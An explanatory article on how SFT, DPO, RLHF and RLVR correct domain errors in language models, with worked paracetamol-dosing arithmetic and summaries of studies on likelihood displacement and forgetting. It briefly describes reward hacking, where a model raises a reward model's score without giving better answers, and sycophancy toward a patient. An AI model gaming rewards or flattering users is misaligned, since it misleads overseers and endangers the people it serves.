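# Supervised Fine-Tuning, Preference Optimisation and RLHF for Correcting Domain-Specific Errors in Language Models

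## The kinds of error and the ways to train them away

Developers build a large language model in two phases. In pre-training, they train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Post-training is all the training that follows. A model that has only been pre-trained, known as a base model, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. After post-training, it answers that the capital is Paris.

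Developers can also use post-training to correct a model that makes errors in a particular field. A hospital may find that an otherwise capable model misjudges drug interactions, or a law firm may find that it cites made-up cases. Some remedies don't change the model's weights. The hospital can, for example, attach a page from a drug reference to each question. Retraining changes the weights, so the correction no longer depends on what is in the prompt. It has four main forms, which differ in the data the developer must supply and in what judges the answers.

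### What data each method needs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs example answers. For the hospital, a pharmacist might write the correct reply to a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin and asks about ibuprofen. Training then makes the model more likely to reproduce that reply, token by token. Language models can also write the examples, as they did for most of the million or so used to train Tülu 3, an open model from 2024.

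Preference optimisation needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. For example, two replies to a patient on warfarin might both mention the risk of bleeding, but only the better one tells the patient to ring the clinic before taking anything. The most widely used form is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the model's odds of producing the better answer rather than the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. The model does not generate new answers during training.

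Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the same sort of comparison but involves more steps. Developers first train a separate network, the reward model, on the human judgements so that it can score any answer. The language model then answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores those answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF therefore needs human comparisons and prompts, but nobody has to write answers to those prompts.

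Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps this loop but replaces the reward model with a program, a test or a known answer. If the question is how many milligrams of paracetamol to give a 20 kg child at 15 mg per kilogram, a short script can extract the number from the reply and compare it with 300. For code, the script runs the program against a set of tests, so many different solutions can pass. Lambert illustrates the limit of this approach with two prompts. A script can check whether a reply gives 77 as the sum of the primes below 20, but it cannot determine whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear, complete and helpful.

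Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, groups RLHF and DPO as preference tuning and contrasts both with RLVR. That grouping makes sense as a way to sort methods by whose judgement the model learns from, but it hides a difference in where the training answers come from, which matters a good deal for correcting errors. Researchers call a model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, call learning on-policy when the model trains on answers it has just generated, and off-policy when the answers come from elsewhere, such as an expert, a stronger model or an earlier version of itself. SFT and DPO are usually off-policy, while RLHF and RLVR are usually on-policy. However, a developer can run SFT on the model's own answers, or collect new preference pairs from the latest version between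 rounds of DPO.

### The InstructGPT pipeline

The usual order of the stages goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from the base model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors, whom they chose with a screening test. They then took three steps:

1. Contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
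2. Contractors ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. This took 33,000 prompts.
3. The fine-tuned model answered 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

The second and third steps can repeat, with people comparing answers from the newest version of the model. Ouyang and colleagues took the method from earlier work on summarising text and on continuing text in a given style. They applied it to many kinds of instructions, and it became the template for later work. They aimed for general helpfulness rather than expertise; close to half of the customer prompts in the ranking data asked for open-ended writing. They also mixed ordinary pre-training text into the last step to limit the drop in performance on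 other language tasks.

SFT comes first because reinforcement learning works by making the better of the model's own answers more likely, so the model must already produce a good answer occasionally. If every answer to a prompt fails the check, or every one passes, the scores provide no basis for favouring one answer over another. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time.

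Training recipes have grown since 2022. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical ingredients, with DPO after SFT. By 2026 developers put far more computing into RLVR, and several train a separate specialist model for each field before merging them into one final model. Lambert finds that laboratories are far from unanimous about merging, however.

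### Five kinds of error

InstructGPT still made simple mistakes after all three stages of training. Ouyang and colleagues mention that it invented facts, gave long hedging answers to simple questions, and failed to notice false premises in instructions. These faults are different, so there is no reason to expect one kind of training data to correct them all. To choose a remedy, it helps to divide errors in a specialist field into five kinds.

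- A fact the model never learned. A regulator approves a medicine after the developers have collected their training text, and the model cannot give the dose. The right number has to come from outside the model.
- A confident answer where the model should abstain. A solicitor asks for a precedent on an obscure point of tenancy law, and the model supplies a case name, a court and a year, all of them invented. Such a false statement presented as fact is a hallucination. No model holds every case, so the gap in its knowledge is excusable. The fault lies in the failure to abstain, which here means replying that it knows of no such precedent.
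- A wrong judgement or inference from known facts. Asked separately, the model states correctly that metformin is unsafe in severe kidney failure and that a patient's blood test shows severe kidney failure. Asked what to prescribe for the patient's diabetes, it recommends metformin.
- A failure that returns when the case is worded differently or made harder. After a correction, a coding model protects database queries against injected commands in short Python exercises. Given the same task inside a long Java program, it writes the unprotected query again.
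- A bad habit of behaviour. A patient writes that his chest pain is surely indigestion, and the model warmly agrees, although it lists the same symptoms as signs of a heart attack when a doctor asks. Flattery of this sort, which researchers call sycophancy, belongs here along with unsafe advice and verbal tics, such as the same disclaimer at the end of every contract summary.

A single wrong answer seldom shows which kind of error caused it. In the metformin case, a tester can ask the model about each relevant fact separately. If it gets one wrong, it may lack that knowledge, and if it gets them all right, the error is in its inference. Removing the patient's own opinion from the question shows whether the model was flattering the patient, and rephrasing the question several ways shows how far the error depends on wording. These checks take little effort compared with a training run, and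 a developer who skips them may spend months collecting expert answers to teach a model something it could already state.

The kinds of error also overlap. In particular, a model corrected for any of the other kinds can still fail on changed cases, because the correction may not extend to them. For example, a model may learn to abstain on questions about invented court cases but continue to invent medical trials.

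### How to measure a correction

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) defines the two main measures of a correction, target gain and non-target drop. The target gain is the model's accuracy on the corrected task after training minus its accuracy before. The non-target drop is the average fall in accuracy over a set of tasks the model was not trained on. A good correction has a large gain and a drop near zero. A positive drop is a sign of forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or knowledge.

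The result then depends on which other tasks go into the set. Chen and colleagues train on one of three tasks (following precise instructions, general knowledge, or arithmetic puzzles) and test on the other two. They also test on a set of mathematics problems and two sets of safety tests, because fine-tuning often weakens a model's safety training. For a medical correction, a set of only other medical questions would miss that kind of damage.

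Papers define "drop" differently. If a model's scores on four tasks it was not trained on change by −6, −2, 0 and +4 points, the drop is 1 point by Chen and colleagues' definition, because the gain on the fourth task offsets part of the losses. *TMS* (2026), which proposes a variant of SFT, uses a forgetting score that ignores gains, so the same changes give an average loss of 2 points. Both definitions are valid, but their figures cannot be compared directly. The stricter one is probably more useful to a hospital or a law firm, since a better arithmetic score does not make up for losing an ability its staff need.

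A high target gain can also mislead if the test questions are too similar to the training questions. To avoid this, the test should use cases that differ from the training ones in a controlled way. Lambert describes a card game that Chu and colleagues used for this in 2025, in which the model must combine four cards to make a target number. In training, the jack, queen and king all count as ten; in the test they count as eleven, twelve and thirteen. A model can cope with the change only if it has learned to do the arithmetic under a stated rule, rather than just the patterns of the old rule. A medical version might keep the clinical problem and change the patient's age, the units of the laboratory values or the order of the story.

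### When a comparison of methods misleads

Evidence that one method corrects errors better than another is weaker when the two arms of the experiment differ in more than the method. One such difference is the source of the training answers. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the answers used for ordinary SFT come from a much larger model, while those used for reinforcement learning come from the model being trained. A difference in results could therefore reflect either the training method or the source of the answers. Chen and colleagues address this by adding a further arm, SFT on correct answers from the starting model itself, which many comparisons lack.

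The methods also differ in how much compute they use. Lambert notes that SFT normally goes through its data once or twice, whereas RLVR may return to the same problems hundreds or thousands of times. According to figures quoted in Türkoğlu's *Large Language Models* (2026), the reinforcement learning stage of the largest InstructGPT model took about twelve times as much compute as SFT. A developer with a fixed budget would want to know what SFT could do with the same resources, including the money for human labels, which such figures leave out.

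Tuning is the easiest of the three to overlook. DPO appeared in May 2023 but produced no notable models for some months. According to Lambert, that changed once developers found that it needed a lower learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Researchers who compared DPO with its rivals that summer might have dismissed it. Researchers risk the same mistake whenever they tune their favoured method carefully but run the baseline on default settings. *RL's Razor (2025)* makes a fairer comparison by using the best trade-offs each method can reach between new-task and previous-task performance, instead of picking one run from each.

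Test scores also vary by chance. Lambert reproduces measurements from the Olmo 3 project in which repeated test runs of the same model on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. A one-point lead from a single run is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better. Training results also vary with the random seed.

### What "SFT versus RLHF" usually tests

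Many experiments that people cite as "SFT versus RLHF" do not use RLHF. They often compare SFT with DPO, which takes less compute, or with RLVR, which needs no human raters. Chen and colleagues write "RL" throughout their paper and explain in a footnote that they mean RLVR. DPO can use the same human comparisons as RLHF, but in its common form the model does not learn from answers it writes during training. In RLVR the model does learn from its own answers, but the score does not use human preferences.

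Findings from RLVR are more likely to carry over to human feedback if they depend on the model training on its own answers than if they depend on an accurate score. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model can learn to raise the score without giving better answers (reward hacking). In a table contrasting the two methods, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) lists over-optimisation of the reward as the main challenge for RLHF and generalisation across tasks as the main one for RLVR. The methods also differ in a way relevant to forgetting, because RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, while many developers of reasoning models have dropped that penalty from their RLVR runs.

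The results also depend on who the raters are. A program that checks a dose against the right number is unaffected by a reply's length or tone, but a person comparing two replies may prefer the longer or more agreeable one, and a person without medical training may not notice that the dose is wrong. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. In a specialist field, a reward model can therefore reflect no more expertise than its raters have. In many recent systems, the raters are themselves models. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model supplies some or all of the judgements and its blind spots replace those of human raters.

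## How each training signal changes the answers

The correct answer to the earlier question of how much paracetamol to give a 20 kg child is 300 mg. Suppose a model gives that answer with probability 0.20, 500 mg (the amount in one adult tablet) with probability 0.60, 150 mg with probability 0.15, and "I don't know" with probability 0.05. SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO change these probabilities in different ways, and the differences largely explain which errors each method can correct.

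A model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Adding 1 to a logit therefore multiplies the result for that token by about 2.7 before the division. Because the probabilities add up to 1, changing one logit changes the probability of every other token too. The arithmetic below treats each of the four answers as a single token with its own logit, although real answers have many tokens, whose probabilities multiply together.

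### The SFT loss

For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y^*$, SFT minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the model (the policy) with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$ is the probability it assigns to token $t$ of the example, given the prompt and the example's earlier tokens. The minus sign makes the loss small when that probability is high. If the example is 300 mg, the loss starts at −log 0.20, or about 1.61.

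Training moves each logit in the direction that lowers the loss. The push on the example answer equals 1 minus its probability, and the push on every other answer equals minus that answer's probability. The four pushes are therefore +0.80 on 300 mg, −0.60 on 500 mg, −0.15 on 150 mg and −0.05 on "I don't know". A single step of size 1 would change the probabilities to about 0.47, 0.35, 0.14 and 0.05. SFT lowers the logits of the wrong doses even though no training example mentions them, and it also lowers the logit of "I don't know". As *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) points out, the push on the example shrinks as its probability grows. At a probability of 0.90, it would be only +0.10.

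In a real network all answers share the same weights, so training on one question also affects the answers to others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked this by fine-tuning small models on 5,000 examples and measuring the probability of various answers to 500 of the prompts after every 25 updates. The example answers became steadily more probable, while the probability of rephrased versions rose at first and then fell. Answers to other training questions also kept becoming more probable, which Ren and Sutherland suggest could explain one type of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with a phrase or fact from another. For example, a hospital's model trained heavily on paracetamol doses might give 300 mg in answers about ibuprofen.

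### The reinforcement learning objective

Reinforcement learning starts from a score, or reward, $r(x, y)$ for each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. In RLVR, a script could give 1 to any answer that contains the correct dose and 0 to all others. In RLHF, the score comes from a reward model, which developers usually fit with the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard form, in which a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. An answer with a reward two points higher should win about 88 per cent of comparisons. The reward model's loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, averaged over the human comparisons.

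With either source of reward, the objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of answers that the model itself generates. With the dosing script it starts at 0.20. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence is the average, over the model's own answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model among answers on which the reward model is still accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. (SFT also amounts to minimising a KL divergence, taken in the opposite direction, a contrast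 that some researchers use to explain forgetting.)

This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the dosing question, a $\beta$ of 1 would raise the correct answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.40, a $\beta$ of 0.5 would raise it to 0.65, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 to above 0.999. The three other answers would keep their original ratio of 12 to 3 to 1, because the script gives each of them a reward of 0. A dangerous dose therefore earns the same reward as "I don't know", so a developer who wants the model to abstain has to change the reward.

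### The policy gradient and GRPO

No computer can average over every possible answer, so reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the update from samples. The policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

The last factor is the direction in weight space that makes answer $y$ more probable. SFT uses the same factor for its example. The advantage $A$ multiplies this direction, and usually measures how much better the answer scored than the model's typical answer to that prompt. A negative advantage reverses the direction and makes the answer less probable.

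In the simplest case, the advantage is the raw reward and there is no KL penalty. The model samples 300 mg one time in five, and each of those samples produces the same gradient as SFT. The other samples earn 0 and contribute nothing, so the average gradient is 0.20 times the SFT gradient.

| | 300 mg (correct) | 500 mg | 150 mg | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
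| SFT: push on the logit | +0.80 | −0.60 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| RL: average push | +0.16 | −0.12 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| DPO on 300 mg over 500 mg: direction of the push | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a popular way to compute the advantage. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains an additional network to predict the expected reward, typically about as large as the language model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, replaced that network with a simple average. The model generates a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets the advantage

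$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose that, of eight sampled answers, two are 300 mg (the correct dose), five are 500 mg and one is 150 mg. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Averaged over the group, the push on the logits is +0.43 for 300 mg, −0.36 for 500 mg and −0.07 for 150 mg. The logit of "I don't know" does not change, because no sample gave that answer.

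The full GRPO objective adds two safeguards:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \left\{\min\left[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A_i\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}\right\}$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the sample. Clipping removes any benefit from moving the ratio more than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in the direction of the advantage (up if positive, down if negative), which limits how far one batch can shift the model. The KL term is the same penalty as before, and dividing by the answer's length, $|y_i|$, averages over tokens. In the basic version, every token of an answer has the same advantage, so when a reply reaches 300 mg through a faulty calculation, training reinforces the calculation too. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each reasoning step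 separately.

Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages on prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65; if four are, each correct answer has an advantage of 1. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) leaves out the division for this reason. With or without it, however, the total push towards correct answers is greatest when half the group is correct.

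### Two differences between RL and SFT

*RL's Razor* describes two differences between the SFT and RL losses. First, SFT trains on fixed answers from an external source, while RL trains on answers the model generates itself. Second, RL can directly lower the probability of wrong answers, while SFT only raises the probability of its examples.

Training can be more or less on-policy. Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases: the model generates new answers at every training step, it generates them at the start of each pass through the data (which they call approximately on-policy), or the starting model generates them once. In the last case, the answers become less like the model's current ones as training changes it. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) is also on-policy, because the model trains on its own answers, guided by a copy that has seen the correct example.

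*DeepSeekMath* tests the effect of freshness on its own. It compares two versions of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is SFT on the model's own answers that pass a correctness check. One version uses answers from the initial fine-tuned model, and the other uses answers from the model as it is being trained. Neither version trains against wrong answers. On two mathematics benchmarks, a 1.3-billion-parameter model did about equally well with both at first, but the version with fresh answers was clearly ahead later in training. This timing fits the explanation that freshness helps, because the two sources of answers are nearly the same early in training.

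*RL's Razor* tested both differences at once on chemistry questions, with four methods:

- GRPO, which uses the model's own answers and pushes wrong ones down.
- "1–0 Reinforce", which uses the model's own answers but ignores the wrong ones.
- SFT, which uses outside answers and has no wrong ones to push down.
- SimPO, a relative of DPO, which uses outside answers and pushes wrong ones down.

The two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, were rewarded using a correctness check instead of human feedback. 1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like SFT. The on-policy methods reached the same accuracy as the other two with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model. Whether the model trained on its own answers therefore mattered more than whether training made wrong answers less likely.

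The dosing example suggests why. Giving correct answers a reward of 1 and all others 0 already lowers the probability of the wrong answer, 500 mg, because probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting the group's average reward gives wrong answers a negative advantage, but it mainly makes the training updates less noisy and doesn't change their average direction.

Lowering a wrong answer can still matter in a single update. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) splits the RLVR objective into a part that raises correct answers, which resembles SFT, and a part that only lowers incorrect ones. The second part contains no information about which answer is right. If an update only lowers 500 mg, it pushes up the other answers in proportion to their current probabilities, by +0.20 for 300 mg, +0.15 for 150 mg and +0.05 for "I don't know". *Beyond the Sampled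 Token* (2025) derives this result for GRPO. The most likely alternative gets the largest boost, and here that is the correct dose, 300 mg. If the second most likely answer were 150 mg, the same update would raise that wrong answer most.

The source of the answers also matters when a question has several good ones. Suppose the 0.20 is split between "300 mg" at 0.15 and "0.3 g" at 0.05, and the script accepts both. The average RL push is then +0.12 on "300 mg" and +0.04 on "0.3 g", so both rise. SFT on the example "300 mg" gives +0.85 to that wording and −0.05 to "0.3 g". The probability of "0.3 g" may rise briefly while that of 500 mg falls faster, but with enough training SFT drives it towards zero. This is harmless for two ways of writing a dose, but more of a concern when a doctor writes one treatment plan as the example and three others would have been equally good.

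However, RL preserves alternative correct answers only on average. *BroRL* (2025) shows mathematically that correct answers missing from a batch of samples can lose probability in that update, and that this loss shrinks as the number of samples grows.

### When the model never samples the right answer

A model can learn from its own answers only if a correct one appears among them, because every advantage is 0 in a group where all the answers fail. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, all $G$ answers fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, as *I-SDPO* (2026) sets out. At $p$ = 0.20, eight answers include the correct dose 83 per cent of the time. At $p$ = 0.001, eight answers include it 0.8 per cent of the time, and even 64, the number that *DeepSeekMath* sampled per question, include it only about 6 per cent of the time.

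Sampling limits RL here. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the exact solution to the RL objective would raise the probability of a correct answer from 0.001 to 0.96, but the algorithm cannot find that solution unless the model samples the answer. In SFT, the developer supplies the answer. At a probability of 0.001, SFT's gradient on the correct logit has a magnitude of 0.999, a thousand times RL's average.

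*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked 64,000 prompts with eight samples each per step, and found that the model went through long stretches of training without a correct attempt on many hard prompts. A weaker model had a larger share of such prompts. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35 per cent of the hard problems within 16 attempts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct sample and model performance, though a weak model would have more of these problems and lower scores even if neither caused the other.

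Most remedies make the correct answer easier to reach during training. *Self-Hinting* adds hints to the prompt and leaves the reward unchanged. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the model the first part of a solution, adjusts the length of that part until the success rate suits GRPO, and then tests the model without it. Verma recommends replacing a pass-or-fail reward with one that has a range of values. For example, a script that checks dosing answers could give partial credit to a reply that multiplies weight by dose but makes an arithmetic error. Verma also recommends logging, from the first training step, the share of groups in which all the scores are identical.

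Researchers disagree about whether RLVR can teach a model to solve anything it could not already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. They counted a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts was correct, a measure called pass@k. The RLVR-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts at each problem solved around 9 per cent more problems before RLVR than after it.

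Lucky guesses could produce such a result, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in one test set. The untrained model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had valid reasoning. They conclude that RLVR makes the model more likely to use solutions it could already produce and narrows the range of those solutions, whereas training on a stronger model's answers can add new ones.

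A later result limits that conclusion. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability, provides guidance from a teacher model on them, and then applies RL. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for models from three families. Yue and colleagues' finding therefore applies to RL that depends on what the model samples unaided, not to every training recipe that includes RL. Both papers suggest that if a model never gives the right dose, its developer should supply some correct answers before applying RL.

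### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the exact solution to the RL objective. If the best policy multiplies each original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, then one can work backwards from the policy to the reward. The reward equals $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels when two answers are compared, so this expression can replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry model:

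$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $g(y)$ measures how much more probable an answer $y$ has become since training began. The loss falls as $g(y_w)$ for the better answer rises relative to $g(y_l)$ for the worse one. Training does not require a separate reward model.

The DPO update raises the log-probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, with a weight that depends on how far training has already separated them. At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the weight is $0.5\beta$ for every pair, even those the model ranks badly wrong. The weight shrinks as the gap widens but never reaches zero, and *The Alignment Paradox* argues that DPO therefore drives gaps to grow without limit. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight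 could make the model's output degenerate.

In the dosing example, suppose 300 mg is the better answer and 500 mg the worse. Raising 300 mg and lowering 500 mg push the logits for 150 mg and "I don't know" by equal amounts in opposite directions, so only the logits for 300 mg and 500 mg change. If the first rises by 1 and the second falls by 1, the probabilities become about 0.56 for 300 mg, 0.23 for 500 mg, 0.16 for 150 mg and 0.05 for "I don't know". The probability of the main error, 500 mg, has fallen by more than half, but 150 mg, which is also wrong, has become slightly more likely. A developer who wants to remove that error needs another pair.

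### When both answers lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, and this gap can widen even when both answers become less likely. Suppose an update raises the logit of the correct dose, 300 mg, by 1, leaves the logit of the rejected dose, 500 mg, unchanged, and raises the logit of 150 mg by 3. The loss falls because the gap has widened in favour of 300 mg. But the probabilities are now 0.13 for 300 mg, 0.14 for 500 mg, 0.72 for 150 mg and 0.01 for "I don't know", so the model is less likely to give the correct dose than it was before the update.

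*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the better answer's probability. It happens because a real network cannot change its logits independently. The model turns the prompt into a vector, and each token's logit measures how well that token's vector lines up with the prompt's. DPO shifts the prompt's vector in the direction of the better token's vector minus the worse one's. If those two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the remainder may line up best with a third token's vector.

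Razin and colleagues showed this displacement with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as "yes". Displacement is a problem when the probability goes to an answer with a different meaning.

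In a more realistic experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO with the sole aim of making models refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two replies to each request from a model and marked refusals as better than compliance. Because the models were already fairly cautious, both replies were refusals for over 70 per cent of the requests. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT.

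Ren and Sutherland describe a related explanation, the squeezing effect. When training pushes down an answer that is already unlikely, most of the probability it frees goes to the answer that was most likely before the update. In the dosing example, one step of size 1 that only pushes down "I don't know" raises the probability of 500 mg from 0.60 to 0.71 and lowers that of the correct answer from 0.20 to 0.16. In the one-token version of DPO, the upward push on the better answer cancels this effect. In real replies, the two answers soon diverge, so the model predicts their later tokens from different preceding text and the cancellation is no longer exact.

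Their measurements fit this account. During DPO on two common preference datasets, every kind of reply they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones. Meanwhile, the log-probability of the sequence formed by the model's most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. This rise was faster than the one SFT had produced for its example answers (−130 to −90). Probability had shifted towards what the model already favoured, which need not be a good answer.

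Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to be worst when the rejected answers come from another source and are unlikely under the model, which is one reason they give for preferring on-policy pairs. But Razin and colleagues saw displacement in the refusal experiment even though the replies came from the models they were training. Sampling pairs from the model is therefore not enough to prevent displacement; the two answers also have to differ enough in the model's internal representation.

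Displacement matters most where few answers are right. Razin and colleagues accept that it may often be harmless in general instruction-following, where many replies are acceptable. When it changes the dose a model gives, however, the new answer is much more likely to be wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about mathematics and reasoning, where several earlier studies found that DPO tends to reduce performance.

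### Remedies for displacement

One approach is to choose better pairs. Razin and colleagues devised the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which adds up the model's internal vectors along each answer, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. When they trained models on groups of 512 pairs, the groups with higher scores showed larger falls in the preferred answer's probability. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the falls, so a developer cannot find risky pairs just by looking for similar wording. In the refusal experiment, keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it.

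Another common remedy adds an SFT term for the preferred answer to the DPO loss. This also prevented the drop in refusals, but it raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. The term may do little more than keep the preferred answer, such as the right dose, about as likely as it was before training. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which studies a loss of this kind, the preferred answers' implicit reward ended between −0.07 and +0.05, close to where it began, while that of the rejected answers fell to −14.2. Nearly all of the separation came from pushing the rejected answers down.

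Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answer less unlikely, so lowering its probability during DPO causes less squeezing. Before DPO, models trained this way lost slightly more often than they won against models trained the usual way, as one would expect after training on worse answers. After four rounds of DPO, they won 69 per cent of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 60 per cent with Claude. These comparisons measured general reply quality, and few developers of a dosing model would want to start by training it on wrong doses.

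Other researchers change the loss itself. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the downward push on a rejected answer once its probability is already low. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes a variant called SquaredPO. Of the preferred answers that became less likely during the first pass through a summarisation dataset, 99.99 per cent fell further in the second pass under DPO, compared with 10.91 per cent under SquaredPO. Such figures show that a variant limits displacement, but not that it gives better answers overall. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed the original after correction for the number of tests.

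Whichever version they use, developers can watch for the problem by logging the probability of the preferred answer during training, because the loss and the gap can both improve while that probability falls.

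## Facts the model never learned

A model cannot know the dose of a medicine that is newer than its training text. SFT on examples that state the dose teaches the model to reproduce it, but also tends to make the model lose facts it already had. Reinforcement learning carries less of that risk because it mostly brings out what the model has already stored, which also makes it a poor way to supply missing facts.

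### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied the problem with short questions such as "Where is Paris located?", which the model had to answer from memory. They first had to find out which facts their model, Google's PaLM 2-S, already held. They put each question to it in ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt they recorded the model's top answer, which it gives when it always picks the most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled at random. They then sorted the facts into four categories:

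- HighlyKnown: the top answer is right under every prompt.
- MaybeKnown: the top answer is right under some prompts.
- WeaklyKnown: the top answer is always wrong, but a random sample is sometimes right.
- Unknown: no answer is ever right. About 36 per cent of the facts fell here.

Next they fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were not in the training data. The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. By 50 passes it had learned everything in the training set, but its test accuracy had fallen. A model trained only on Unknown facts answered 95.6 per cent of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at the peak and 55.8 per cent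 after 50 passes.

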